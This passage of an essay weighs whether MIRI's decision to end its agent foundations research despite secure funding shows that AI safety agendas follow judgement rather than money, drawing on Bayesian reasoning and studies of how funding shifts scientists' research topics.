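Both calculations also assume that someone picked MIRI first and then looked at what it did. But people discuss MIRI's case because its outcome was surprising, which makes it weaker evidence. For example, each of 30 well-funded research groups might have a 5% chance of making a change like MIRI's over some period if agendas mainly follow money, and a 15% chance if they mainly follow judgement. For a group picked at random, the ratio is 15/5, or 3, as before.

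But suppose someone searches all 30 groups for an example. The chance that at least one has changed is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, if agendas mainly follow money, and 1 − 0.85³⁰, or 99%, if they mainly follow judgement. The search will probably succeed either way, so success is only about 1.26 times as likely if agendas mainly follow judgement. Finding an example therefore raises the probability that they do from 50% to 56%.

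The table shows the same calculations for people who start with other beliefs.

| Initial belief that agendas mainly follow judgement | After MIRI's case, if its money was secure (ratio 3) | If its falling reserves count as pressure (ratio 1.5) | If someone searched 30 groups for a case (ratio 1.26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 27% | 24% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 56% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% | 83% |

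Someone who starts out fairly sure that money decides most agendas would still think so in every column, and reasonably.

Counting how many groups changed course with and without financial pressure would give better evidence. Suppose 12 of 20 groups that lost money changed their agendas. Money would matter a great deal if only 3 of 20 well-funded groups did the same, but would make no visible difference if 12 did. MIRI could be one of the 3 or one of the 12, so its case alone can't establish how much money matters.

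Nobody seems to have made this count for AI safety. It would be harder than it sounds, because a group that continues its research has no reason to announce it, whereas MIRI and the interpretability teams published explanations when they changed. Whoever did the count would also have to decide what qualifies as a change. Closing a team surely does, but a new emphasis within the same team is a less obvious case.

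### What happens to scientists' topics when their funding changes?

Other sciences have many more researchers to count. One influential comparison is between two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, usually funds a specific project for three to five years and is unforgiving if the project fails. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, chooses promising scientists, typically supports them for at least five years, and lets them change direction. If it drops someone, it keeps paying them for another two years while they look for other funding.

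*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) illustrates the risk of the NIH's approach with the case of the geneticist Mario Capecchi. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway. It worked, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for it, but he believed his funding would have stopped abruptly if he had failed.

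To see whether HHMI's terms encourage such gambles, Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom it appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young biologists, who depended mostly on grants from the NIH and similar funders. They removed people without a reasonable match, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists and compared how much each group's work changed.

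HHMI's support raised the number of papers its scientists published by 39% and nearly doubled the number that ranked among the most cited 1%. The scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The subject keywords on their new papers overlapped about 10% less with those on their old ones. Their output didn't begin to diverge from the comparison group's until four or five years after the appointments.

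HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, so this isn't a perfect natural experiment. Its committee may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The money may also have mattered as much as the freedom, since HHMI's research budgets were generous and its scientists published no more papers per dollar. If HHMI had simply picked the best people, the rise in failures would be harder to explain.

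According to the study, an organisation with secure, patient funding will explore more and abandon more. This partly explains why MIRI would drop an agenda it could afford to continue. Secure funding removes one reason to abandon research, but it also makes trying something else less risky.

But HHMI gives this freedom to the scientists, while at MIRI it belonged to the leaders who controlled the budget. They used it to end other people's research. A member of the agent foundations team was in some ways closer to Capecchi's position, and would have been out of work if the people paying for the research lost patience.

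Myers (2020) asked in *The Elasticity of Science* how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch topics. NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for a topic it has chosen and calls for applications. Myers used software to measure how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rarer shared topics. He then estimated how this similarity and the money on offer affected who applied, accounting for scientists' tendency to avoid crowded competitions.

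Scientists required a lot of money to move away from their past work. They valued staying one standard deviation closer to it, a fairly small step, about as much as four times the expected funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft, which put the cost at an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no dollar figure.

Myers illustrates the size of the step with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and working on a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be an average one. He estimates that the scientist would need about four times the expected funding to find the average project as attractive as the close one. Most outsiders would struggle to see these projects as different fields, and the gap between logical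 induction and experiments on language models is far larger.

The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) also stresses how strongly scientists prefer familiar subjects. Ranking in the top 1% for how closely their past work matched a funding call had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether scientists applied as ranking at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer also mattered, but much less.

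Myers may have overestimated how much it usually costs to change topics. NIH staff told him that they often use these funding calls to fill gaps, so scientists may have already been avoiding those topics. Biologists also have expensive equipment to replace, and a single instrument can cost more than $100,000. A theorist doesn't have this problem, but would still have to give up years of specialised knowledge.

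These results suggest that people with secure funding will mostly stay near what they already know unless somebody makes them a very large offer. Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant fit this pattern, as they continued with agent foundations even after their funding stopped. MIRI seems not to fit, because it moved from mathematics to campaigning without any such offer, but it did so largely by changing its staff. A few people, like Barnett, moved from alignment to governance, but MIRI mostly parted with theorists and hired writers and policy researchers. It therefore avoided much of the cost of getting scientists to change subject, which is what Myers estimated.

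Grants can sometimes change what established researchers study. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who had won US government grants for clean energy with similar scientists who hadn't. The winners' later papers moved closer to the subject of the grant. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an agency that tries to attract newcomers to energy research, and smaller for the National Science Foundation's general calls.

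On this evidence, funders who want a particular subject studied can change what people work on, while general support changes it less. The largest gift MIRI received before 2024 came with limits on timing but not on subject, so Popp and colleagues' results give no reason to expect it to have pushed MIRI towards policy.

When scientists lose funding, many leave rather than switch topics. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied American laboratories that depended on a single major NIH grant. When the funding stopped for more than 30 days, staff became 3 percentage points, or 40%, more likely to no longer be working in the United States. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, studied the American military's much larger cuts to university research funding in the 1970s. Young scientists with military funding in 1970 were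 more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry.

MIRI had the money to keep its agent foundations team but let the team go anyway. From the researchers' side this looked much like a funding gap, so someone looking only at data on scientists' careers might wrongly conclude that the money had run out.

### Does MIRI's refusal to pay count against the research?

Some people have drawn a more practical lesson from MIRI's savings. In an online discussion, someone complained that AI safety research often does more to help companies build AI than to make it safe. Another participant agreed about popular subjects such as interpretability and testing models for dangerous abilities, but not about some approaches with less money and fewer people.

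A third person cited MIRI, which had plenty of money saved, but whose leaders still didn't think technical safety research was worth funding because it couldn't produce results soon enough. This person thought MIRI's long experience and good record meant its judgement should have some bearing on the less popular approaches too. They exaggerated slightly in saying that MIRI had stopped funding all safety research, since it still supported a small amount.

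The defender of those approaches agreed that MIRI's earlier work probably wouldn't produce many useful results, but didn't accept that this covered all of agent foundations. The defender was optimistic about several other subjects:

- natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will tend to form the same concepts because the world itself favours them
- singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that helps explain how neural networks learn
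- computational mechanics, which studies the simplest model that can predict a process as well as possible
- incomplete preferences, which concern agents that can't rank every pair of options

As far as the defender knew, Yudkowsky and Soares had paid attention only to natural abstractions. The defender also advised the other person to argue for the conclusion directly rather than cite an organisation they trusted.

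MIRI's savings make its judgement more informative. When a poor organisation drops a project, outsiders can't easily tell whether its leaders doubted the work or couldn't pay for it. At MIRI, they can mostly rule out a lack of money. But the judgement is still the opinion of a few people, and its value depends on how well they knew the research. Soares and Yudkowsky knew logical induction and the problem of self-trust about as well as anyone, so their view of those subjects deserves much more weight than their view of one they hadn't studied.

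The opinion of MIRI's leaders is also easy to count more than once. They had expressed deep pessimism about alignment well before 2024, so someone who already knew this learned little from the closure except that the leaders were willing to act on their view. Because they had worked closely together for years, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of two people who had reached the same view separately.

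The defender's reply doesn't refute everything MIRI's leaders believed. If Yudkowsky is right that people as they are now can't solve alignment, they won't solve it with singular learning theory either. But people can examine that general argument about human ability and institutions for themselves, and MIRI's secure funding adds almost no support to it.

### Four conclusions that go too far

MIRI didn't need a financial crisis to stop one kind of research, but it needed a good deal of money to start something else, so its case doesn't show that an agenda can always change without money. An institute with the same beliefs and three months of savings could have closed its research team, but it would have struggled to hire a communications team afterwards. MIRI's case also doesn't change the fact that money clearly mattered in others, such as the projects that ended when FTX collapsed.

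**Agent foundations failed on its merits.** MIRI's announcement doesn't support this, since it objected only to how long the research would take.

MIRI's decision is still some evidence against the research, because the people who gave up on it had once been its strongest supporters. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review is better evidence because its advisers examined particular results, but Open Philanthropy became somewhat more favourable a year later.

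MIRI's withdrawal doesn't support the view that prosaic alignment rose because of evidence. MIRI's leaders moved from theory to policy and communications, as MIRI confirmed in its 2024 communications strategy. MIRI had enough money to hire experimenters, as Thiergart wanted, but mostly chose not to, which if anything counts slightly against prosaic alignment. A move to experiments on language models would have been a striking endorsement, because MIRI's leaders had been critics of prosaic alignment.

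The growth of prosaic alignment isn't by itself good evidence for the approach, though there may be good evidence elsewhere, because the field also grew as funders asked for experiments on language models and AI companies offered well-paid jobs. Comparing researchers who have permanent university posts with those who depend on grants could help separate these influences. If both groups moved from theory to language models at about the same rate after ChatGPT, evidence or fashion would be a more likely cause than money. If the grant-holders moved much faster, money would look more important. The comparison would still assume that both groups would have moved at similar rates if their funding had been equally secure, but people with permanent posts tend to be older and more settled in their subjects.

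Secure funding removes one reason to distrust MIRI's decision, but its leaders could still have judged wrongly because they were overconfident or because close colleagues tend to think alike. It may even have weakened a useful check, since MIRI wasn't holding fundraisers when it closed the team and didn't have to defend the choice to donors who might have wanted the research to continue.

People who trust MIRI cite its long experience, since it worried about advanced AI before almost anyone else. One critic argues that MIRI's record on AI progress over the same two decades undermines its claim to special insight. Later events may not settle this disagreement. If governments agree to halt the most advanced AI, they might do so after an accident that would have alarmed them without MIRI's help. If they refuse, MIRI's leaders could still have been right to try, since they always thought the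 policy work would probably fail.
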